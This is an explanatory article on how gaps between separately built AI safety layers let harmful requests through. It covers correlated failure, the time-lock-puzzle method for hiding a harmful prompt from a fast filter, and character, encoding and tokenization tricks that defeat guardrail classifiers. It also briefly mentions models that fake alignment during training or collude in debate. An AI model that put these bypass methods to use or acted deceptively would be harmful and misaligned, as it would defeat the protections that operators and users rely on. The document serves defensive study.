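# How mismatches between separately built AI safety layers create exploitable gaps

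## What the safety layers are and how they can disagree

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. Companies that offer one to the public rarely rely on the model alone to refuse dangerous requests, such as a request for help making a weapon. They add safety layers, which are components meant to stop harmful use. The model and all the layers a request passes through make up a pipeline. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) describe the usual arrangement in *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*: a filter on incoming requests, training that makes the model itself decline, and a filter on the answer before the user sees it. Most of these filters are classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, in this case harmful and harmless.

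Safety layers built by different teams sometimes treat the same request differently. A mismatch is a difference between layers in what input they receive, how they interpret it, what they forbid, how strict they are, or where they run. Some mismatches are deliberate and useful, but others leave gaps that harmful requests can get through, either by accident or because someone searched for them.

### One request through a pipeline

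Suppose a school runs a cookery assistant for its pupils and wants no recipes that contain alcohol. When a pupil asks about a dessert, the question first reaches the wrapper, the software around the model that adds instructions, filters, tools or routing. The wrapper puts the school's instructions, and perhaps the earlier messages of the conversation, in front of the question. An input filter, a classifier that judges the user's prompt before the model answers, then scores the prompt. If the score is too high, the wrapper sends back a fixed apology without running the model.

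Otherwise the model reads the prompt. Its developer has given it refusal training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests, so it may politely refuse. This layer sits in the same weights, the numbers learned in training, that produce the recipes, so the school cannot swap it out like a separate program. A probe can run alongside the model as it works. The probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, the values it computes on the way from prompt to answer. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) note in *SoK*, a survey of more than forty methods for guarding language models, that such checks typically need access to the model's internals. Customers who rent a closed commercial model lack that access, so they cannot add a probe.

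After the model writes its answer, an output filter checks it, often without access to the prompt. Some pipelines use an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt and answer together. Meta's Llama Guard can work this way.

In the technical paper on their study, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, write the rule for a pipeline with two filters formally. The input filter is a function $f_q$ that takes the prompt $q$ and returns a number between 0 and 1. The output filter $f_r$ does the same for the answer, $m(q)$. Each filter has a threshold, $t_q$ and $t_r$. The pipeline releases the answer only if

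$$f_q(q) < t_q \quad \text{and} \quad f_r(m(q)) < t_r$$

and otherwise returns something else, for example an empty string. Say the school sets both thresholds at 0.5. The pupil's question about trifle scores 0.2 and passes. The model's recipe, which includes a glass of sherry, scores 0.8, so the pupil gets nothing.

This rule has no separate term for refusal training. A refusal is one of the values $m(q)$ can take, and the output filter lets it through because it contains nothing harmful. More importantly, each filter takes a single text as input, while harm depends on two. McKenzie and colleagues measure harm with a function $H(q_0, r')$, where $q_0$ is the attacker's original, undisguised request and $r'$ is the answer. The release rule doesn't compute $H$. The input filter scores the disguised prompt before there is an answer, and the output filter scores the answer without the request.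 Even an exchange classifier, which scores the prompt and answer together, receives the disguised prompt instead of $q_0$.

A jailbreak is a change to a harmful request that gets a harmful answer out of the system. A universal jailbreak is one method that gets past the safeguards on most harmful requests in a domain. An attack is adaptive if the attacker adjusts it to the particular defense, and it transfers if it was developed on one model or layer and works on another. Attacks are usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. Wang and colleagues also measure the share of jailbreak attempts that a single guardrail lets through. The two rates can differ widely, because the model may still refuse a prompt that gets past the input filter. Testing one filter on its own therefore does not show how well the whole pipeline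 will work.

Because harmless requests also have to pass every layer, each added layer or lowered threshold can increase over-refusal, the blocking or declining of such requests. McKenzie and colleagues set the thresholds in their experiments so that every pipeline refused 15% of a set of harmless queries, a rate they call impractically high for most applications. A company with paying customers has to be more lenient, so it must let some doubtful text through.

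### Why different teams build the layers

Part of the reason is that a filter runs on every request, including harmless ones, so it adds delay and expense for everybody. McKenzie and colleagues allowed only filters smaller than the model they guarded, and they expect most real deployments to do the same. Their guarded model had 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and their best filter had 9 billion. Lists of forbidden words need little computing power and are easy to understand, as Wang and colleagues point out, but they become less reliable when a jailbreak follows no known pattern. A second language model acting as judge handles such cases better but needs far more computing power. The position in the pipeline also affects the choice of tool. Checks on the answer may add further delay because they have to wait for the model to produce it.

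Layers also come from different suppliers. In the test pipelines of McKenzie and colleagues, the model came from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, while the filters included Google's ShieldGemma and Meta's Llama Guard. The researchers who combined them had made neither the model nor those filters. Some of the filters were designed to read a prompt and an answer together, but the pipelines gave them only the answer and left the prompt blank. This was a reasonable choice for the experiment, and it shows how a component can end up doing a different job from the one its makers intended. Wang and colleagues use the term "siloed innovation" for the wider situation, in which many groups have each built guardrails for their own product, setting or type of attack, with no common scheme for comparing them.

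Even inside one company, the layers can change separately. On November 9, 2026, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which its announcement, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), describes as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users. Organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Mowshowitz's commentary, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), says the only difference is that Mythos has more permissive safeguards. Two customers can therefore send the same prompt to the same weights and get different results because the surrounding layers differ.

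The earlier releases in this series show that the layers change at different speeds. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it described the classifiers as "separate AI systems" that keep the main model from responding to suspected misuse. They covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using Claude's answers to train a competing model). Flagged requests went to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user was told. Anthropic had made the classifiers stricter than ideal, and they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The company planned to refine them after launch and to create a program for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones.

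By September, Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, had the same biological safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Its cybersecurity safeguards had changed to let all users search source code for vulnerabilities, and they raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch. These differences were deliberate and are not evidence of a gap. But they limit how long a test of the whole pipeline stays informative, because the combination that testers examined in June was no longer the one on sale in September.

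### Five kinds of mismatch

Layers can differ in how much text they examine. Wang and colleagues sort guardrails by whether they examine single words, a whole prompt or answer, or an entire conversation. In the school's case, when a pupil asks for "the one from yesterday", the input filter receives only those words, while the model also has yesterday's conversation about rum cake. Even a whole conversation can be too little to reveal an attack that operates across many requests. Anthropic began keeping 30 days of traffic from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 partly to defend against such attacks.

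Two layers can also interpret the same text differently. A filter that works only in English passes a question about *baba au rhum*, and the model, which can process French, supplies the recipe. A filter's detection method can create a mismatch too. Some early filters measure perplexity, roughly how improbable text is as ordinary writing. Wang and colleagues explain that these filters can catch attacks containing strings of gibberish, but that a fluent attack looks normal by this measure.

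Layers that agree on the meaning may still forbid different things. The school's input filter covers only cocktails, while the model's training also covers desserts with liqueur in them. A narrow filter leaves every other subject to the other layers, whether or not the people who built those layers know this.

A filter's strictness depends on its threshold, the score at which it blocks. If two filters both forbid alcohol and both give tiramisu a score of 0.6, but one blocks at 0.5 and the other at 0.7, only the first will block it. The same threshold can also be stricter on one classifier than on another, because each calculates scores differently. To compare filters fairly, McKenzie and colleagues adjusted each pipeline's thresholds until all the pipelines refused the same share of harmless queries.

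The last kind concerns where a layer runs. The school's website sends every question through the filter, but its phone app calls the model directly. Timing can also leave a gap. Many services stream an answer as the model writes it, and McKenzie and colleagues warn that part of a harmful answer may then reach the user before the output filter triggers.

Some of these differences are more dangerous than others. If two filters check the same text for the same thing and one is stricter, the stricter one decides, because the release rule requires both to pass the text. The result is over-refusal, but nothing gets through that the stricter filter would have stopped. Exploitable gaps appear when the layer that should block something receives less input than the model does, or can interpret less of it, because the model can then act on a meaning the filter didn't detect. They also appear when a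 route bypasses a layer, or when the builders of each layer have left a topic to the others.

### Defense in depth

Defense in depth means using several layers so that one can catch what another misses. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all cite it in their safety plans. The best-known illustration comes from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester who studied how accidents happen in complex organizations. He compared each defense to a slice of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but in different places, and a hazard causes an accident only when holes line up through the whole stack. Safety specialists in aviation and health care have used this comparison widely.

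A second copy of the same layer adds nothing because it has the same holes as the first, so layers must differ to catch each other's misses. But an attacker can also exploit those differences. The hazard in Reason's Swiss cheese model doesn't adapt to the layers, whereas an attacker can study them and try again after each failure. The attacker may also be able to shape a separate piece of text for each filter, since the input filter checks the prompt and the output filter checks the answer. McKenzie and colleagues built such an attack one layer at a time, and it succeeded on 71% of the requests in a test set where an ordinary attack had succeeded on none.

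Layers need to be different, but some differences create openings. Which differences help depends partly on correlated failure, a second problem that is easy to confuse with mismatch. A correlated failure occurs when two layers miss the same inputs more often than chance would predict. Suppose the school buys an input filter and an output filter from the same supplier, and both work only in English. The input filter misses *baba au rhum* in the question, and the output filter misses it in the recipe. This is a correlated failure between the filters, and there is also a mismatch between the filters and the model, which can process French. Replacing one filter with one that works in French would help with both problems. In other cases the remedies conflict, because making two layers more alike closes a mismatch but may also give them the same blind spots.

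An output filter that cannot see the prompt may misjudge an answer whose meaning depends on the question. An exchange classifier avoids this problem by reading the prompt and the answer together. McKenzie and colleagues nevertheless left exchange classifiers out of their pipelines because such a classifier reads the user's own words, as the input filter does, so one jailbreak could get past both. They still expect real pipelines to include exchange classifiers for cases that would otherwise be ambiguous.

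## What probability theory says about stacked layers

Probability theory gives an exact formula for how much a second safety layer adds to the first, based on each layer's miss rate and the correlation between their misses.

### The chance that both layers miss

Take two layers that judge the same harmful requests. Let $b_1$ equal 1 when the first layer misses a request and 0 when it catches it, and define $b_2$ the same way for the second layer. The layers miss shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the requests. A request gets through only if both variables equal 1, so the chance of a joint miss is the average of the product $b_1b_2$. The covariance of two variables is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which means that

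$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2 + \mathrm{Cov}(b_1,b_2).$$

The correlation $\rho$ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. A variable that equals 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Substituting gives

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Suppose each layer misses 10% of harmful requests. The product is then 0.01 and the square root is 0.09.

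| Correlation $\rho$ | Chance that both miss | Share of the first layer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.055 | 45% |
| 1 | 0.1 | none |

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) point out in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, their study of jailbreak defenses, that the usual argument for stacking relies on the top row. They add that even with a positive correlation, a second layer still helps if it blocks anything that the first lets through.

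The formula also shows why the two best layers may not make the best pair. Suppose the first layer misses 10% of requests. Adding a layer that misses 30% independently of the first brings joint misses down to 3%. Adding one that misses only 10%, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first layer's, brings them down to 5.5%. The independent layer is the better choice as long as it misses less than 55% of requests.

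Correlations are hard to compare across pairs of layers, because $\rho$ can reach 1 only if both layers miss equally often. If one layer misses 10% and the other 2%, $\rho$ can be at most about 0.43. At that value, the worse layer misses everything the better one misses and so adds nothing, even though 0.43 looks like a moderate correlation.

Similar arithmetic applies to over-refusal. If five layers each independently block 1% of harmless requests, the pipeline blocks $1 - 0.99^5$, or about 4.9%, of them. If all five block the same 1%, the pipeline blocks only 1%. An operator therefore wants layers that miss different harmful requests but wrongly block the same harmless ones. To keep the total at 1% with five independent layers, each layer can block only about 0.2% of harmless requests. This usually requires raising the blocking thresholds, which makes each layer miss more harmful requests.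 An extra layer is worth adding only if it catches more harmful requests than the higher thresholds let through.

### Redundant programs that fail together

Engineers faced the same question decades earlier with software for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run on each input, and the system uses the majority's answer. The expected gain in reliability depended on the assumption that programs written independently would fail independently.

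Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption. Working from the same specification, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students could not discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests and compared their results with a reference program's.

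The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were correct on more than 99.9% of the tests. If failures were independent, two or more programs would be expected to fail together on about 126 tests, given their individual failure rates. They failed together on 1,255, including two tests on which eight programs failed.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. To check whether three points lie on a line, a program can measure the angle they form, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer forgot one of these two cases. The mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another. The first program failed every time the second did, yet the correlation, counting only these failures, is about 0.4. In a preliminary analysis, all the common faults involved programs from both universities, so separating the teams had not prevented such overlaps.

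Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one application and did not claim that N-version programming never works. Some proponents of the method still attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had misdescribed it. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in their review *Modelling software design diversity*, report that in the same data, voting among three of the programs was on average about ten times as reliable as a single program. Some groups of three nevertheless did worse than some single programs.

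Any one layer in a safety pipeline can block a request without a vote among the layers. The closest match in Littlewood and colleagues' review is a nuclear protection system with two channels, either of which can shut down the reactor. That system fails only if both channels fail, which is the event in the formula above.

The review also explains why separate teams produce correlated failures, using a model that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985. Let $\theta(x)$ be the difficulty of input $x$, meaning the chance that a newly written program fails on it. Assume that the teams work so independently that, for any given input, one program's failure tells us nothing about the other's. Both then fail on $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over all inputs, this becomes

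$$P(\text{both fail}) = \big(E[\theta]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult. Otherwise the failures are positively correlated, because a failure by one program is a sign that the input was hard.

Two filters can miss many of the same requests even if neither supplier copied the other, because disguised requests are hard for both. Suppose 90% of harmful requests are plainly worded and each filter misses 1% of them, while the other 10% are disguised and each filter misses 91% of those. Each filter then misses 10% overall. Even if the filters are independent within each group, both miss about 8.3% of all harmful requests, and the correlation between their misses is 0.81.

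Making the teams use different methods can reduce the overlap, because they then find different inputs difficult. The extra term becomes the covariance of two difficulty functions, which can be negative. If it is, the two layers fail together less often than independent layers would. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming this for a real system. They also warn that a very different method may produce such poor programs that the pair becomes less reliable. They conclude that developers must measure how strongly failures depend on each other.

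Programs written by AI show the same pattern. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 specification to five AI coding tools, which used 23 models and wrote in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the original kind of acceptance test. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Even among 158 pairs of failing programs from different tools, 87 failed on exactly the same tests.

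Voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the failures. The vote could not correct a mistake that two of the three programs shared.

The earlier study used only one specification, whereas *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered 224 programming problems and twelve models. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. That share fell below 30% when all the programs came from the same model, so mixing models helped.

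### Layers with a common origin

These experiments tested programs that had a correct answer to find, not safety filters. They are relevant to filters because the layers of a pipeline can also share origins. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that using different teams or suppliers is no longer good evidence that failures will be independent. Two separate companies can adapt the same base model or train on much of the same public text, so an input filter from one and an output filter from the other could have the same blind spots. Ghanem discusses AI systems that write, defend and test software, and presents the claim that all three fail together as a hypothesis nobody has yet tested directly.

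Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply similar reasoning to alignment techniques, which are methods for making AI systems behave as people intend. In their example, ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, it is one in ten. To judge which case is closer to reality, they ask whether each of seven techniques would be vulnerable to seven general failure modes, meaning conditions under which a technique has a real chance of not providing safety.

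Three of the techniques turn out to share almost all of their failure modes:

- reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings steer the training
- a variant in which another AI system supplies the ratings, guided by written principles
- weak-to-strong generalization, in which a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model

All three fit into the standard way of training language models. A model that only pretended to be aligned during training might defeat any of them. They also depend on answers being easier to judge than to produce. Combining them may therefore add much less protection than their number suggests.

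Other techniques share fewer weaknesses. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, which might expose a deceptive model but could fail if the two systems colluded. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activations. It involves no second system to collude with, but a model that became deceptive early might evade it. Dung and Mai see promise in combining the two techniques, although their analysis lists one weakness that both share, which is that the model may generalize from its training in dangerous ways.

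Dung and Mai judged each case conceptually, from the literature and from how the technique works, and they describe the result as exploratory. Marking two techniques as vulnerable to the same condition doesn't show how often the condition would occur or whether both would then fail, so $\rho$ can't be estimated from their table. They also covered only training and design methods, not monitoring, so the analysis applies more to the refusal training inside a model than to the filters around it. It gives a reason not to count similar training methods as separate layers, but it doesn't show how often a filter and a trained model miss the same request.

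### Why an attacker breaks the calculation

The joint-failure formula describes an average over a set of inputs. A random generator supplied those inputs in the 1986 experiment, but a deployed system gets them from its users, some of whom are looking for inputs that get through every layer.

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, carried the difficulty model over to this setting. Their example is a network with two intrusion detectors, $A$ and $B$, which miss attack $x$ with probabilities $\theta_A(x)$ and $\theta_B(x)$. If $P(x)$ is the chance that the next attack is $x$, then

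$$P(\text{both miss}) = \sum_x P(x)\,\theta_A(x)\,\theta_B(x).$$

The owner can estimate the two miss probabilities by testing the detectors, at least for each type of attack. But the attackers determine $P(x)$ and can change it after testing ends.

In the earlier example, 8.3% of harmful requests got past both filters when one in ten was disguised. If attackers learn that disguise works and use it every time, about 83% get past both, although neither filter has changed. The correlation falls from 0.81 to zero, because every request is now equally hard. The layers have almost stopped working, but an owner who looked only at the correlation would conclude that they had become independent. A correlation is useful only together with the miss rates and the mix of requests that produced it.

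A determined attacker searches for the input most likely to pass both layers. The risk then depends on the maximum of $\theta_A(x)\theta_B(x)$ over all the inputs the attacker can find, which can be high even when the average is low. Even without such a search, repeated attempts raise the chance of success. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of passing both layers, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63% after 100 attempts and about 95% after 300. Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal may need far fewer attempts, while some requests may fail in every form.

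Littlewood and Strigini note that intruders may exploit a newly discovered hole intensively until someone closes it, so they treat the time until the first successful intrusion separately from the rate of intrusions afterwards. They also explain that each additional server adds work for an attacker who has to guess a different password for it, but if all the servers have the same software defect, an attacker who breaks into one can break into the rest with almost no extra effort.

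They still see a use for probability in security, because the owner doesn't know what attackers will try and can use probabilities to reason about that uncertainty. They advise measuring the miss rate for each type of attack and choosing layers whose weaknesses differ. This helps because two layers together never miss more attacks of one type than the better layer misses alone. If every known type faces at least one strong layer, attackers gain less by switching between types. The protection is weaker against a type that nobody tested, and an attacker can still search within a type for the cases that the strong layer misses.

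### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that researchers don't measure the quantity in the joint-failure formula when they attack each layer of a pipeline separately and check how much the lists of successful harmful requests overlap. They distinguish three quantities, which differ in the inputs the layers face.

To test for behavior-level co-vulnerability, a researcher checks whether an attacker can get the same harmful behaviors, such as instructions for making a particular weapon, past each of two layers by writing a new prompt for each. In the school's cookery assistant, a pupil might get a rum cake recipe past one filter by asking in French and past another by misspelling "rum".

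To measure prompt-level co-failure, a researcher gives both layers the same prompt and records whether both let it through. The formula applies to this quantity. The two cookery filters might do well on this measure if the one that misses French catches the misspelling and the one that misses the misspelling catches French.

The assembled-stack residual is the success rate of an attacker who targets the whole pipeline as it runs. It is the figure that matters most to the company deploying the system.

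As the rum cake example shows, two layers can fail on the same behavior without failing on the same prompt. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the example of fluent prose, which gets past a perplexity filter but doesn't help against a classifier that judges meaning. Conversely, two filters that never block anything fail together on every prompt, but separate attacks on them may still succeed on different behaviors because the search for a working prompt involves chance. The overlap in behaviors and the overlap in prompts are sure to agree only if every attack that works on one layer also works on the other.

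Neither figure predicts how often attacks would succeed against the assembled stack. An attacker may be able to elicit a behavior past each layer separately but not with a single prompt that has to get past all of them. The overlap between the lists would then make the pipeline look weaker than it is. Testing a fixed set of prompts can make the pipeline look stronger than it is, because an attacker who faces the whole pipeline can write new ones.

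The layers can also affect each other. The formula describes two layers that judge the same input, but a real pipeline runs its layers in order. If one layer rewrites the prompt or adds an instruction, the next layer receives different text than it did when researchers tested it alone. Running the same layers in a different order can therefore change the result.

This confusion is easy to make. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that an earlier version of their work described defenses as failing "on the same inputs" when each defense had faced different prompts. When they later attacked combinations of defenses as a whole, most combinations let through more harmful requests than the separate tests had implied.

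## When a filter and the model read the same text differently

Network engineers met this kind of mismatch in the 1990s, when companies began to install intrusion detection systems, which monitor the traffic on its way to a computer and raise an alarm when they detect an attack. Thomas Ptacek and Timothy Newsham pointed out in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (1998) that these systems can't reliably predict how the computer will interpret the traffic. Data travels in small packets that can arrive damaged, overlapping or out of order, and operating systems differ in which packets they keep and how they reassemble them.

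Suppose a monitor looks for the word "rum". An attacker sends the letters r, x, u and m in separate packets and damages the packet with the x, so that the computer will discard it. If the monitor keeps the damaged packet, it reads "rxum" and raises no alarm, while the computer reads "rum". An attack can also get through if the monitor discards a packet that the computer keeps, because part of the attack is then missing from the monitor's copy. Ptacek and Newsham got attacks past all four of the commercial products they tested. A longer list of forbidden words would not have helped, because the monitors were checking a different message from the one the computers acted on.

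An input filter in front of a language model must likewise predict how the model will interpret a prompt, usually with less computing power and different training.

### Hiding a prompt from a faster filter

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to prove that, for some models, no input filter that runs much faster than the model can catch every harmful prompt without also blocking ordinary ones. The proof applies even if the filter learned from the model's answers during training, but it assumes the filter has no access to the model's weights.

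The proof relies on time-lock puzzles. A time-lock puzzle hides a message that anyone can recover, but only after a set amount of computation. In the version that Ronald Rivest and colleagues proposed in 1996, the maker picks two large secret prime numbers, $p$ and $q$, multiplies them to get $n$, and picks a random number $r$. The solution is

$$s = r^{2^t} \bmod n,$$

which is the remainder after dividing $r^{2^t}$ by $n$. Anyone who has only $n$ and $r$ must square $r$, keep the remainder, square that, and so on $t$ times. Each step needs the result of the one before, so adding more computers doesn't help. The maker has a shortcut, because someone who knows $p$ and $q$ can replace the exponent $2^t$ with its remainder after division by $(p-1)(q-1)$.

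If $p=7$, $q=11$, $r=2$ and $t=10$, then $n=77$. A solver squares ten times and gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The maker divides $2^{10}=1024$ by 60, gets a remainder of 4, and calculates $2^4=16$ directly. Real puzzles use enormous primes and far more squarings. After decades of experience with this kind of calculation, cryptographers assume that solvers have no shortcut of their own, but nobody has proved it.

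The attack in the proof then goes as follows:

1. The attacker encrypts a harmful prompt, using the puzzle's solution as the key, and joins the result to the puzzle. Without enough time to solve the puzzle, a filter cannot tell this string from random digits.
2. Language models choose their words partly at random. The attacker takes a model that writes innocent prompts and feeds it the string in place of its random numbers. The output is an ordinary prompt, such as a question about pastry, but its exact wording depends on the string.
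3. The protected model works backwards from the wording to the string, solves the puzzle and decrypts the harmful prompt.
4. The model answers the harmful prompt. When a prompt contains nothing hidden, the model answers it normally.

Let $G$ be the program that writes innocent prompts and $G'(m)$ the attacker's version, which hides the harmful prompt $m$. Let $F$ equal 1 when the filter blocks a prompt. For some fixed $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, every filter whose running time grows more slowly than $t^{\varepsilon}$ satisfies

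$$\big|\Pr[F(G'(m))=1]-\Pr[F(G)=1]\big| \le \lambda^{-\Omega(1)}.$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the size of the secret numbers, and the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as $\lambda$ grows. A filter that blocks 1% of innocent prompts therefore blocks about 1% of the disguised ones too. The innocent prompts must vary enough to carry the string, because a program that always wrote the same question would have no choices in which to hide it.

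### How far the theorem applies

The proof constructs a model that searches its prompts for time-lock puzzles, which no ordinary chatbot does. In the formal version, the model also has a list of the harmful prompts it might find. Ball and colleagues concede that this behavior may be contrived. They reply that an outside body with no access to a model's weights would need a filter that works for every model, so a single counterexample rules out a guarantee. They add that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. In 2016, for example, a thief stole more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network by using a flaw that experts had considered a theoretical curiosity.

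The reply refutes the claim that a fast external filter can make any model safe. It is weaker when a company filters its own model, because the company can examine the weights and has no reason to build in a puzzle solver. The theorem also concerns the worst case, so it doesn't estimate how many attacks would succeed against a particular pipeline.

The theorem also requires the filter to be much faster than the model. A filter that needs a tenth of the model's time doesn't meet this condition, because $t/10$ does not grow more slowly than $t^{\varepsilon}$. Real filters are often smaller than their models by only a fixed factor, as in the pipelines McKenzie and colleagues built, and the proof doesn't settle whether such filters could work.

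The theorem establishes only that vulnerable models exist, although Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) said the result should hold for any filter-based system. Experiments are needed to determine whether ordinary models are vulnerable in a similar way.

*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the same work, reports small experiments that ran 1,097 jailbreak prompts through two filters. Llama Guard let 34% through and ShieldGemma 79%. When the prompts were encoded in simple ways, Llama Guard let through between 66% and 88%, depending on the encoding. ShieldGemma's rate, already high, changed much less.

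The results for plain prompts are weak evidence for the theorem's explanation. Llama Guard, with 8 billion parameters, was larger than two of the three models it protected, so the filter being smaller than the model can't fully explain its misses on those prompts. The results for encoded prompts fit better, but they show only that the filter passed the text. The paper gives two examples, both with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, of a model understanding text that the filter missed. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested the same general idea on unmodified commercial chat products. It obtained harmful answers to at least 11 of 12 requests on each of four products, while three others resisted.

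Ball and colleagues prove a separate result about output filters, which holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. It applies to answers whose harm is very hard to determine. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering the company away from certain kinds of client. They acknowledge that an output filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognize. The result therefore doesn't rule out a filter that looks for rum in recipes.

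### Filters with a limited number of tries

*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, July 2026) examines a different limit. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay observe that safety training usually makes harmful answers less likely without making them impossible. They argue that if a filter can query the model at most $q$ times per prompt before it selects an answer, some harmful answers will still reach users for any fixed $q$.

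They give proof sketches for two versions of the argument. One uses cryptography, as Ball and colleagues do, to make harm depend on a feature no efficient filter can detect. The other concerns filters that receive only statistical summaries of the model's behavior. For these, the remaining harm is at least proportional to $d/m$, where $d$ measures the complexity of the boundary between harmful and harmless and $m$ is the number of queries. This lower bound falls as $m$ rises, so it doesn't imply that a fixed amount of harm will always remain.

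The experiments gave filters 1, 4, 16 or 64 queries per prompt. With a filter that sampled several answers and kept the one with the lowest risk score, the harmful share changed as follows:

| Model | 1 query | 16 queries | 64 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron-3-Super, 120 billion parameters | 24% | 12% | 9% |

The larger model's rate was still falling, by a quarter between 16 and 64 queries, so it may not have reached the plateau above zero that Dutt and colleagues infer. The cause of the remaining harm is also uncertain. If every answer from the smaller model had an independent 42% chance of being harmful, 16 harmful answers in a row would occur about once in a million prompts, and a filter that could recognize a harmless answer would almost always have one to choose. Either the model gives harmful answers to some prompts nearly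 every time, or the filter often picks a harmful answer when a harmless one is available.

Both explanations are plausible. The filter scored answers by keywords, and the researchers also used keywords to decide which answers counted as harmful. The filter also had to return one of the model's answers, whereas a deployed pipeline can send a fixed apology when a prompt never produces a harmless answer. The experiment is informative about methods that use little compute to choose among answers, but it doesn't establish a minimum level of harm for pipelines that can refuse.

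### Altered characters

A filter and a model can read the same text differently even when no cryptography is involved. People can usually read a word in which numbers replace some letters, and large language models often can too, but a small classifier may not have learned to. In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) tested six filters against this kind of change, using 78 jailbreaks and 476 prompt injections, which are texts written to make a model follow instructions that its operator did not intend. They altered each prompt in 12 ways, such as adding accents, invisible characters or look-alike letters, and counted how often each filter classified the result as harmless.

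For prompt injections, the average results were:

| Filter | Unaltered prompts missed | Altered prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, version 2 | 16% | 20% |
| Meta Prompt Guard | 0.2% | 70% |
| Microsoft Azure Prompt Shield | 41% | 72% |
| Protect AI, version 1 | 62% | 77% |
| Vijil Prompt Injection | 1% | 88% |

The sixth filter, from Nvidia, detects only jailbreaks. It missed 13% of them unaltered and 73% altered. The table's columns are only roughly comparable, because the percentages for unaltered prompts come from a set of 650 attacks, some of which the researchers later removed. Even so, the filters clearly differ. Azure Prompt Shield and the first Protect AI filter already missed many unaltered injections, so the alterations only partly explain their high miss rates on altered text. Meta's and Vijil's filters caught almost every attack until its characters were altered.

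Hackett and colleagues also used programs that swap or misspell words and keep adjusting a prompt until the filter passes it. These got only 3% of injections past Meta's filter but 68% past version 2 of Protect AI's, whereas altered characters had got past Meta's filter more often. How well a filter handles one kind of change doesn't reliably predict how well it handles another.

The researchers suggest that a filter could miss text the model understands because the two learned from different data, and because some filters also accept shorter inputs or recognize fewer characters. But they measured how the filters handled altered prompts much more carefully than how the model did. They checked whether the altered prompts still worked, and they acknowledge that this needs more rigorous tests. Some alterations may have confused the model as well, in which case getting past the filter would have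 gained the attacker nothing.

### Unusual tokenization

Even when the characters are the same, a model can receive them split into different pieces. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are short strings from a fixed vocabulary, and converts each token to a number for the model. Developers usually build the vocabulary by starting with single characters and repeatedly joining the most frequent pair of neighboring tokens in a large body of text into a new token. Common words end up as one token, while rare strings remain in several pieces.

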